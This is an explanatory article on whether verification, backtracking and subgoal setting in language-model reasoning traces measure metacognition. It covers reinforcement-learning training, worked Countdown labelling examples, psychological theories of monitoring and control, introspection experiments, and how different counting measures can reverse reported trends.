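# Verification, backtracking and subgoal setting in language models as measures of metacognition

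## What are verification, backtracking and subgoal setting?

Verification, backtracking and subgoal setting are patterns in the text that a language model writes while it works on a problem. Verification means checking a result the model has reached, either against a condition or by recalculating it. Backtracking means abandoning an earlier step or approach and replacing it. Subgoal setting means naming an intermediate target before working on it. People do all three when they solve problems, so researchers often count them in a model's writing and treat the counts as evidence of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

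### Reasoning models and their training

The behaviours are easiest to see in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before the final answer. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI announced an early reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), o1 learned in training to correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's trace, so outsiders who want to count these behaviours need a model whose full trace is public.

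The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in January 2025, and its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training. DeepSeek started from a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not trained further. It then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. For a maths problem the check compares the model's answer with the known one, and for code it runs test cases. The only other reward, of equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, so the reasoning itself was not graded.

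For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. The training algorithm scored each output by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, and we ignore the reward for tags, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same score, so training makes a check in a successful output more probable whether or not the check helped. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME 2024 during training, and its responses grew steadily longer.

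### The definitions

Verification, backtracking and subgoal setting are three of the four behaviors that Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) identified in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, which studies why some models gain more than others from reinforcement learning. They define verification as "the systematic checking of intermediate results", as in "Let's verify this result by...". Backtracking is "the explicit revision of approaches when errors are detected", as in "This approach won't work because...". In subgoal setting, "a complex problem is broken down into manageable steps", as in "To solve this, we first need to...". The fourth behavior, backward chaining, works from the desired outcome back to the starting point, as in "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by...".

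Gandhi and colleagues also describe the behaviours a second time, purely as patterns in the text. In this version backtracking is text that contradicts and replaces earlier steps, and verification is text that compares an outcome with the criteria for a solution. The two versions are not quite equivalent. "When errors are detected" refers to an event in the model, and a model could write text that contradicts and replaces an earlier step without having detected anything. Anyone who labels a trace has only the text to go on, so in practice the words mean the textual patterns. (Many papers also speak of reflection or self-reflection, which usually covers verification and backtracking together.)

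Gandhi and colleagues chose these four behaviours for two reasons. The first is that they differ from ordinary language model output, which is usually linear, with each step building on the one before and nothing revised. The behaviours make the text look more like a search, with attempts, dead ends and returns. Gandhi and colleagues compare them with the habits of a mathematician who checks each step of a proof, retreats from a contradiction and splits a theorem into lemmas. The second reason is that the behaviours are well defined and easy to identify in a model's output. They leave other behaviours for later work, including identifying what one already knows, which is arguably closer to metacognition than any of the four.

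Other researchers have changed the list. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It used the original framework but tracked "enumeration" instead of backward chaining.

### One puzzle, sentence by sentence

Much of this research uses Countdown, a number puzzle named after a television game show. The player combines a set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number once. It needs little mathematical knowledge and a fair amount of trial and error. One puzzle in Gandhi and colleagues asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Here is a short trace, invented for illustration, that solves it:

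"8 × 4 = 32, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3. 25 + 3 = 28 and 30 − 28 = 2. That is not 8. Instead, 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8. Then 8 × 4 = 32, the target."

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 4 = 32, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Backward chaining and subgoal setting | It works back from 32 and names 8 as an intermediate target |
| 25 + 3 = 28 and 30 − 28 = 2. | None | Plain forward arithmetic |
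| That is not 8. | Verification | It compares the result, 2, with the condition |
| Instead, 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8. | Backtracking | It drops the attempt through 28 and puts another in its place |
| Then 8 × 4 = 32, the target. | Verification, arguably | It finishes the calculation and also notes that the result matches |

The opening sentence fits two labels, and there is no good reason to pick one. The writer works backward from 32 to get 8, and 8 is the subgoal. The two behaviours will often coincide in Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to label the behaviours, with a separate question for each, so a sentence like this can count towards both.

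The last sentence is ambiguous for a different reason. Only the words "the target" distinguish it from another step of arithmetic. A strict reader might say that the model is announcing its answer, while a lenient reader might say that it is checking the answer against the puzzle. Readers could therefore count either one or two verifications in the trace.

The labels also don't depend on whether a check is correct. If the trace had contained "5 + 3 = 9, which is not 8", that would still count as verification, despite the arithmetic error. The labels also miss any check that the model doesn't write down. If "That is not 8" were deleted, the count would include one fewer verification, although the model would still try the same combinations in the same order. Something similar happened during training. Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at first wrote remarks such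 as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Gandhi and colleagues observed that it later tried one candidate after another until it hit the target, without writing any evaluation in between.

### Inside one trace, or outside it

Verification, backtracking and subgoal setting, as described here, occur within a single trace that a model writes in one go. Two other procedures look similar and often have similar names.

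One is external search, in which a developer samples many traces for the same problem and uses a separate rule to choose among the answers. With a majority vote over 64 samples, o1's average on the 2024 AIME rose from 74% to 83%. It reached 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 samples per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. This can work even if no sample contains a check or a change of course, and a model writing one sample usually has no access to the others. In more elaborate systems, the language model proposes and rates steps, but a conventional search algorithm does the backtracking by determining when to return to an earlier point.

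The other is a second prompt that asks the model to look at its answer again. The model writes the review, but a person or a program decides to ask for it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, measured both kinds of reconsideration and got opposite results. Of more than a million traces, mostly from small models, about 6.3% contained an unprompted change of strategy, and in mathematics those traces were correct less often than the rest. When they gave a small Qwen model the same question again with an added line beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", its accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. A gain from prompted review is therefore poor evidence that a model's spontaneous rechecking helps.

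### From the Logic Theorist to the "aha moment"

Researchers have studied machines' working for signs of how they solve problems for almost as long as artificial intelligence has existed. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. They could have it print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, including those that failed, and compare the printout with what people say when they think aloud. In a footnote, they warned that thinking aloud is behaviour like any other, and that what one infers from it about inner processes is "another question". They thought this question was fairly easy to answer for the program, because they could establish exactly how the printout corresponded to its internal steps. Researchers can't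 take this shortcut with a language model, because nobody wrote its internal steps.

In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), Simon and Newell presented a general theory in which a person with a hard but solvable problem searches a space of possible states one step at a time, using rules of thumb to keep the search small. Their General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist, set subgoals by comparing the current state with the goal and trying to reduce the difference. The 2025 list of behaviours draws explicitly on this tradition.

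Language models had little chance to pick up such habits from finished solutions, which leave out the mistakes. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tried training a small model on the mistakes as well. They had conventional search algorithms play Countdown and wrote out everything the algorithms did as text. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a compact example of the format, in which the task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5:

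- The search multiplies 2 by 5, which leaves 3 and 10. It tries 13 and 7, marks each as unequal to the target, and goes back to the start.
- It multiplies 2 by 3, which leaves 5 and 6. Both 11 and 1 miss, so it goes back again.
- It adds 2 and 3, which leaves 5 and 5, and 5 + 5 reaches the target.

A model trained on half a million records of this kind solved 51.3% of puzzles with new inputs, even though about 43% of the records never reached their target. An identical model trained only on the direct solutions solved 25.7%. Training on written-out search can evidently help, but the model learned to backtrack by imitating the log of a mechanical procedure.

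DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such logs to imitate during its reinforcement learning, which is why one passage in its report attracted so much attention. An intermediate version of the model was working on an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, arrived at a fourth-degree polynomial, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and squared both sides again, and the published excerpt ends before any new approach appears. DeepSeek presented this as a model learning to rethink without being taught how. By the definitions above, the excerpt is closer to verification by recalculation than to backtracking.

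*DeepSeek-R1* also uses "aha moment" for a trend across training. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The count of ten "reflective" words, including "check", "mistake" and "but", rose five- to sevenfold over the whole run. Some of this rise may be due to longer responses, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and responses promptly got longer. The finished R1 is a separate model from R1-Zero, and its conversational tone also comes from the thousands of examples of human-like thinking that DeepSeek first trained it on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1 often writes "wait" or "alternatively" when it reconsiders.

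Signs of the behaviour were already present in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave it 500 maths questions and found "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its answers. The behaviour can also occur without this tone. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, point to a replication in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without ever using such language.

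How much reinforcement learning increases these behaviours seems to depend on the base model. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B showed them from the start and changed little. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%.

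## Why are these behaviours taken as signs of metacognition?

The developmental psychologist John Flavell presented metacognition as a new area of research in his 1979 article *Metacognition and Cognitive Monitoring*. He distinguished what people know about their own thinking, such as which strategies work for them, from the experiences they have while thinking, such as the feeling that they haven't understood a page. He also distinguished strategies by their aim. A student uses a cognitive strategy when she rereads a chapter to learn it better, and a metacognitive one when she quizzes herself to find out whether she knows it well enough for an exam. But quizzing herself can also improve her knowledge, so an observer can't always tell which aim the behaviour serves. The same difficulty arises when a language model checks its arithmetic.

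### Monitoring and control

An influential account of how metacognition works comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, who studied how people manage their own memory. They divide thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as memorising a list of words. The meta level contains a model of the object level, something like a running simulation of it. Information flows between the levels in both directions:

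- In monitoring, the object level informs the meta level, which updates its model.
- In control, the meta level changes what happens at the object level by starting, continuing or stopping an action.

Nelson and Narens compare monitoring with listening to a telephone handset and control with speaking into it. The relationship between the two levels is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level.

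A student preparing for an exam judges how well she would recall an item later and compares that with the mastery she wants. If she expects to fall short, she keeps studying, perhaps with a different strategy. Otherwise, she moves on. Her judgment is monitoring, and her decision to continue or stop is control. The judgment can be poor. In one experiment by Nelson and a colleague, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens still regard introspection as critical, because a system can use even a distorted picture of itself to change its behaviour.

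Monitoring can also occur without control. Nelson and Narens mention a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but can't affect it. Similarly, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* that the stated confidence of nine language models predicted whether they were right but had no consistent relation to how long they reasoned.

The classic work on control in mathematics is Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992). He had more than a hundred videotapes of students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened. One pair spent the full 20 minutes this way and afterwards couldn't say how the approach would have helped. A mathematician given a difficult problem spent more than half of his time trying to understand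 it. He remembered fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students did, and he had many bad ideas. He solved the problem because he kept track of how each idea was going and dropped the unpromising ones.

Schoenfeld tried to teach this habit in his course. While students worked in small groups, he would ask them what they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts were of the stubborn kind, and students solved more problems. Control was only one of the course's major goals, so other parts of the course may explain some of the extra solutions. But the results suggest that people can learn self-monitoring from outside prompting.

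### How the behaviours fit

The behaviours from the previous section seem to fit this framework well. Verification looks like monitoring, because the model checks how an attempt turned out. Backtracking looks like control that follows monitoring, because the model abandons an attempt that has gone badly. Subgoal setting looks like planning, which Nelson and Narens place at the start, when the student decides what she wants to achieve and how.

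Each match is imperfect. Schoenfeld charted his solvers' time under six activities, including verifying. He separately marked the mathematician's remarks about the state of his solution, such as "I don't know exactly where to start here". That remark is about the solver, whereas a line like "That is not 8", from the Countdown trace in the previous section, is about a number.

A system can backtrack without monitoring itself. The search programs that produced the Stream of Search data were programmed to go back whenever a branch missed the target. Backtracking is better evidence of control when it follows a sign of trouble, as when two of Schoenfeld's students noticed that they were making no progress and started again. Counting backtracking alone doesn't show whether it followed such a sign.

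Subgoal setting fits metacognition least well. In Nelson and Narens's framework, the student plans using judgments about herself, such as how hard each item will be for her to learn. A subgoal like "I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3" contains no such judgment. It does answer Schoenfeld's question about how a step will help, so it is evidence that the work is directed at a goal.

### Why researchers look at the trace

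Researchers have practical reasons to use these behaviours as a proxy for metacognition. Counting them requires only text, so it works on a model whose internals are private, as long as the developer shows the full trace. It also works on open-ended tasks that have no right answer, such as writing a business plan. Confidence-based measures usually need a right answer, because they compare a model's confidence with whether it answered correctly.

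The method also has a precedent in psychology, where researchers have long asked people to think aloud while solving problems. The standard defence of this practice is *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). It treats what people say as data that a theory of their thinking has to explain, like reaction times or eye movements, rather than as a direct view of the mind. Ericsson and Simon's theory is that people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to at that moment, which is held in short-term memory. When people are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

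Ericsson and Simon were responding in part to Nisbett and Wilson, who doubted in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have much direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment they review, people wrote essays against their own views under conditions known to shift opinions. Their opinions did change, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behaviour using general theories about causes, and that these explanations are correct only when the theory happens to fit the case.

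Reasoning traces hold up fairly well in this dispute. A model writes its trace during the task, without being asked to explain its behaviour, whereas most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns people who had to explain or describe a change in themselves. Ericsson and Simon also offer a useful standard. People's general statements that they used subgoals are weak evidence, since they could say so without consulting any memory of their work. A report is much harder to explain away if it names specific subgoals that suit the problem and match the other evidence. By this standard, "I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3" is better evidence than "Let me break this into steps", and a recalculation is better evidence than "Let me double-check".

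Reasoning traces are only partly comparable to people's think-aloud reports. Ericsson and Simon justify think-aloud reports with a theory of how people produce them, and there is no comparable theory for language models. A person's speech is also supposed to be a by-product of thinking, while a model computes each new word from the words it has already written, so its trace is part of the computation as well as a possible description of it. Training that rewards only correct answers, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's largely did, also does not directly reward a model for describing its internal processing accurately.

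### From a written check to self-monitoring

Written out in full, the inference from a check in the trace to metacognition goes like this:

1. The trace contains a check.
2. The check reflects an actual evaluation of a result, as opposed to a habit of wording.
3. The evaluation concerns the model's own thinking, as opposed to the problem.
4. The evaluation uses information about the model's own processing that isn't available in the text.
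5. Therefore, the model monitors its own thinking.

The safest premise is that the trace contains a check. Readers can test this by labelling the sentences in the trace, and although they may disagree about borderline ones, many cases are clear.

It is less clear that the check reflects an evaluation, because models could have picked up the wording from their training text. People write "wait" and "I made a mistake" on the web, and developers look for such passages. *DESIGNER* (2025), which describes a method of generating training data for reasoning, includes a prompt that gives web text one point each for subgoal setting, verification steps and backtracking, and lists "Wait" and "I made a mistake" among the examples. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents of mathematical pretraining text for the behaviours. They also trained a small Llama model to produce them, by fine-tuning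 it on traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been prompted to write for this purpose.

This doesn't show that the checks are empty. Schoenfeld's students also learned to monitor themselves because somebody kept prompting them, and no one would say that their monitoring was fake for that reason. What matters is whether the model now checks when there is something to check. On this point, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, have a discouraging result. They had GPT-5 label each step in the traces of four reasoning models as reflective or not. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the trace, and for every model the share was highest on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME problems they also used. If a sense of difficulty triggered the checks, one would expect the opposite. (The measure is a share of steps, however, so harder problems might simply require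 more plain calculation between checks.)

The premise that the evaluation concerns the model's own thinking is weaker still. Checking that 25 + 3 = 28 is arithmetic, and it may be no more metacognitive than the original addition, even though it evaluates an earlier result. A calculator program that performs every sum twice does the same kind of work, but few people would say it thinks about its own thinking. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the structure of reasoning traces, notes that most self-verification in reasoning models focuses on logical validity. Checking validity is part of solving the problem well. The paper also calls it debatable whether models' written reasoning is meant to resemble human thinking.

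Long and colleagues try to exclude ordinary task work, such as calculating or applying formulas. Their rubric counts a step as reflective only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and also monitors, evaluates or revises it. This brings the count closer to the psychological concept, but it makes the rubric depend on phrases such as "let me reconsider", which are the easiest part of the behaviour to imitate. The rubric may also miss a real check that a model carries out without comment.

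The remaining premise concerns information the text doesn't contain. When a model rereads its steps and finds a mistake, it uses evidence that any reader has. A teacher who finds the same mistake in a student's homework is monitoring the student's work, but needs no access to the student's mind. Recent research on introspection in language models explicitly tests whether models rely only on such evidence.

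### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an experiment must meet two conditions to establish introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model's report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, as in "I guessed that answer". They re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection.

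In one kind of experiment, a model has to predict labels that researchers have derived from its own hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used short statements about everyday acts, some of them unethical. They trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to separate the unethical acts from the others, and sorted the statements into two groups by its output. They then gave the model some labelled statements, and it predicted the labels of new ones with accuracy well above chance. But the groups largely follow from what the statements mean, so the model could succeed just by identifying which group contains the unethical acts.

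To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The groups still depended on the model's hidden states but no longer matched any obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. In another version, Ji-An and colleagues had derived the groups from the main directions in which the hidden states varied. A simple classifier that saw only the model's initial representation of the input words did at least as well as the model in that version.

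Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) about conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might have learned that Paris is the capital of France and then read a prompt that favours Rome. It had to predict which of three levels described the strength of a belief in its hidden states. For the learned belief, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier that saw only the initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". These results show that the models could have earned their scores without access to their states, though they don't prove that the models lack that access.

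In the other kind of experiment, Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". They sometimes did, and they rarely reported one when there was no injection. Nothing in the prompt reveals the injection, so a model that detects it is using privileged access to its own state. However, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, and the model might be detecting only that.

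Singh and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They used open-weight models because the Claude version that Lindsey tested isn't available outside Anthropic. When "injection" and "no injection" were the only choices, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. With a third option for a manipulated prompt, Llama scored near chance and strongly favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

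The models' reports might therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues still leave open the possibility that the models can introspect. They accept that a model could genuinely monitor its states and identify what they contain without identifying where the content came from, and that developers could probably train a model to pass the harder test.

Passing would not settle the matter either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity exceeds a threshold. The reports could be very accurate, although nothing in the system represents its state as a state. They suggest three kinds of stronger evidence:

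- The internal feature behind the report responds to different examples of what it supposedly represents, such as several kinds of abnormal processing.
- Later processes use the feature as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge or change course.
- The feature follows the thing it supposedly represents when researchers separate that thing from its usual cues.

### Applying the conditions to a written check

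Singh and colleagues tested self-reports, not reasoning traces. What follows is an inference from their conditions and not one of their findings.

When a model writes "30 − 28 = 2. That is not 8," everything needed for this verdict is already in the text, so another model that read the same lines could reach it too. The check is therefore not evidence of privileged access. The same is true of verification in general, because an outsider can also compare a result with a condition or recalculate it.

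The timing of a check could be more informative than its content. Suppose a model rechecks one step out of twenty, and that step is wrong but looks no more doubtful in the text than the others. The model may have responded to something in its own processing. Researchers could test this by giving the trace to a second model of similar ability and asking it to predict where the next check will come. If the second model predicts the checks as well as the first model's own internal signals do, the text is probably enough to explain them. If it does worse, it becomes more plausible that the first model has privileged access to its own processing, although the two models might just have different habits. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) addresses that complication in a different setting. It compares models' answers to questions about language while controlling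 for how similar the models' internal predictions are, and finds no introspection.

Second-order computation is harder to establish. "Wait, I may have made a mistake" appears to describe the model's thinking, while "That is not 8" is about a number. But a feature that responds to long calculations could make the first sentence more likely without representing anything about the model's reliability, much like the threshold rule. Better evidence would be a single internal feature that responded to arithmetic slips, misread questions and dead ends alike, and that changed what the model did next. To find it, researchers would have to look inside the model or intervene on it, rather than count more of these behaviours.

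### The functional reply

A defender of the proxy can answer that these conditions are too strict, since they concern introspection in a strong sense. On a functional view, metacognition is any process that assesses the work in progress and uses the assessment to guide it, whether or not an outsider could have made the same assessment. Singh and colleagues themselves acknowledge a philosophical tradition in which people know their own minds indirectly, through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. On that view, a model that learns about its reasoning by rereading it might be doing roughly what people do.

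*Metacognition*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also connects metacognition with feedback loops, in which a test compares the present state with the desired one, an operation reduces any difference, and the test runs again. The correction "That is not 8. Instead, 30 − 25 = 5" fits this description well. This may be all the metacognition that matters to someone who mainly wants to know whether a model will catch its errors.

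The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. If any feedback loop counts as metacognition, then a thermostat has it, and so did the General Problem Solver, which set subgoals. Nelson and Narens also require the meta level to contain a model of the object level. Even the weakest functional reading requires a check to affect later steps, so the words "let me verify" aren't enough by themselves. Only an experiment can determine whether a particular check has that effect.

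Part of the disagreement is about what "metacognition" means. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Papers often use the word for plain reflection and revision of a model's output, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. The survey also includes stricter uses. In one paper it cites, metacognition means the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations. In another, a related term means maintaining performance by changing strategy when the task's constraints change and failing to adapt would make performance worse. A model that often writes "let me check" would count as metacognitive under the loosest use, but the stricter ones would require evidence about its internal states or its ability to adapt.

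## How are the behaviours counted?

Anyone who counts these behaviours has to decide how to find them in a trace and how to turn the findings into a number. Either decision can change the result, sometimes enough to reverse a trend. The short Countdown trace from the first section, in which the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, is a convenient test case:

"8 × 4 = 32, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3. 25 + 3 = 28 and 30 − 28 = 2. That is not 8. Instead, 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8. Then 8 × 4 = 32, the target."

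### Keyword lists

The easiest method is a word search, in which a program counts how often words from the researcher's list appear in the traces. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, used one while training reasoning models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. Their list has seven entries: "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The number of matches per token fell as the traces became shorter, then rose again later in training, although the traces stayed short.

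A word search gives the same answer every time, but it can miss behaviours or overcount them. The Countdown trace contains none of the seven entries, so it scores zero, even though the model rejects a result and changes course. It also lacks "check", "mistake" and "but", which were on DeepSeek's longer list. In a problem about passengers who wait 12 minutes for a bus, however, the trace may match "wait" several times before the model has reconsidered anything. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "Wait, wait. Wait." would count as three matches for a single interruption.

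Keywords also don't separate the behaviours well. "Wait", for example, can introduce either a check or a change of approach. Liu and colleagues treat "recheck" as a sign of backtracking, though it fits verification at least as well.

### Asking a judge about the whole trace

Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trace and labels the behaviours it finds. Gandhi and colleagues had the model under study write solutions of up to 1,024 tokens each. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model they chose to balance cost and capability, four questions about each trace. Each question covered one behaviour and included examples. For verification in Countdown, one example was "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". They asked the judge to count distinct occurrences of each behaviour, and averaged its counts over the traces.

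The judge ran at temperature 0, so it always picked the most probable next token. This makes the counts repeatable, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong. The judge also has some freedom in interpreting the word "distinct". If a model tries six combinations and writes "no" after each one, the judge could count six verifications or one systematic check.

In the Countdown trace, a judge should find one case of backtracking, one of subgoal setting and one of backward chaining. The number of verifications is less certain:

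- "That is not 8" is a clear case, and it closely resembles the example in the prompt.
- "Then 8 × 4 = 32, the target" is arguable, as the first section explained.
- "5 + 3 = 8" reaches the subgoal. A generous judge might count this as a successful check, since the model needed an 8 and now has one. A strict judge would call it arithmetic, since the model doesn't comment on the result.

The answer could therefore be one, two or three.

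A judge can also be asked the simpler question of whether a behaviour occurs at all. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a model had failed before reinforcement learning, including 87 maths problems and 37 science problems for Qwen2.5-7B. They gave GPT-4o the correct responses that the model wrote to these problems after training. For each of six behaviours, GPT-4o returned 1 if the response contained it and 0 if it didn't. They classed subgoal setting and summarization as planning, and the other four behaviours as self-reflection: verification, backtracking, backward chaining and "anticipation" (anticipating inaccuracies or exploring alternative solutions).

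Zhang and colleagues call the average of these scores a behaviour's "contribution" to success. They found that the planning behaviours scored highest, and concluded that spontaneous self-reflection does little to help models solve problems. But this average is only the proportion of correct responses that contain the behaviour. A verbal habit that appeared in every response, right or wrong, would score 1, the maximum. Backtracking that appeared in 20% of correct responses and 2% of incorrect ones would score 0.2, although it would be a good sign of success. Estimating a behaviour's contribution would require at least comparing how often it appears in correct and incorrect responses.

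Checking whether a behaviour is present is also of little use when every response contains it. Liu and colleagues started from models that were already reasoning models, and they note that backtracking naturally appears in every response from such models, especially on hard problems. They therefore supplemented their keyword search by measuring each behaviour's share of all the behaviours found by a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini. They sampled 16 responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and gave all 480 to the judge. In the prompt, they described backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and enumeration (working through cases exhaustively), and invited the judge to report other useful behaviours. The judge returned a list of behaviours, each with a quoted example.

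As training shortened the traces, backtracking fell from over 30% of the listed behaviours to just above 10%. The shares of verification and enumeration stayed roughly stable, and the share of subgoal setting rose slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that training removed unnecessary backtracking while preserving the core of the reasoning.

Two features of the prompt make the figures hard to interpret. First, the judge could invent labels, and the full list of 14 includes both "Creative Analogy and Abstraction" and "Creative Analogies and Abstractions". Each item counted under an extra label lowers the other labels' shares. Second, the prompt asked only for "beneficial" behaviours. A judge that followed it closely would leave out pointless reversals, so the figures couldn't show whether those became rarer.

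### Labelling every step

A judge can also label the whole trace piece by piece, including the ordinary calculation. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Apriel-Reasoner* to compare a 15-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. They used two prompts for GPT-5.4.

The first prompt tells the judge to cut the trace into consecutive steps. Joined together, the steps must reproduce the original exactly, so the judge can't skip filler or stop at the first final answer. How long a step should be is up to the judge. The second prompt supplies the list of steps and asks for exactly one label for each. Four of the labels are the behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues, and the others are problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer and "other". Several rules keep the labels apart:

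- Verification covers only the check. If the check fails and the model changes course, the change of course is backtracking.
- A step is backtracking only if it reverses course. Moving on to the next calculation isn't enough.
- A step is subgoal setting only if the model announces the target before working on it. Calculating an intermediate result is forward reasoning.
- If a step's conclusion already appeared in an earlier step, the label becomes "other", even if the step looks like verification.

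The rule about repeated conclusions strongly affects what counts as checking. Recalculating a result to confirm it is a standard form of verification, but under this rule it will often be classed as "other", a category Pardinas and colleagues describe as non-productive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment" would probably be classed as "other" too.

On AIME 2025 problems, verification rose from 5.3% of steps before reinforcement learning to 8.1% after, backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%, and subgoal setting from 0.5% to 1.4%. Steps counted as "other" fell from 21.4% to 14.2%. Part of that fall could be due to less rechecking. If so, the model may have checked itself less in one way while its verification score went up.

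### From labels to a number

Most published figures are versions of four measures. Let cⱼ be the number of times a behaviour occurs in trace j, bⱼ the number of labelled behaviours of all kinds in that trace, tⱼ the trace's length in tokens, and N the number of traces. Σ is the sum over all traces.

| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean count | Σcⱼ / N | How long the traces are, and whether a few of them supply most of the cases |
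| Presence rate | (number of traces with cⱼ ≥ 1) / N | Whether the behaviour occurs once or fifty times in a trace |
| Share of behaviours | Σcⱼ / Σbⱼ | Whether the behaviour itself became more or less frequent |
| Rate per 1,000 tokens | 1,000 × Σcⱼ / Σtⱼ | How often the behaviour occurs in a whole solution, and how wordy the model is |

A researcher could truthfully report that backtracking increased, decreased or stayed the same, depending on which of these measures they used. Suppose that before training, each trace has 2,000 tokens and 10 labelled behaviours, 3 of which are backtracking. After training, each trace has 8,000 tokens and 40 labelled behaviours, 5 of which are backtracking. The mean count rises from 3 to 5, but the share falls from 30% to 12.5% and the rate falls from 1.5 to about 0.6 per 1,000 tokens. The presence rate stays at 100%.

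Pardinas and colleagues calculate a variant of the share, dividing by all steps instead of all labelled behaviours, so their percentages are much smaller. Their 5.6% for backtracking and the 30% in Liu and colleagues therefore don't show that one model backtracks five times as much as the other.

The same caution applies to subgoal setting, which was among the leading behaviours in Zhang and colleagues but made up less than 2% of steps in Pardinas and colleagues. The studies used different models and problems, but the difference in measures alone could produce such a gap. If a model announces one plan at the start of every 100-step trace, subgoal setting has a presence rate of 100% but makes up only 1% of steps.

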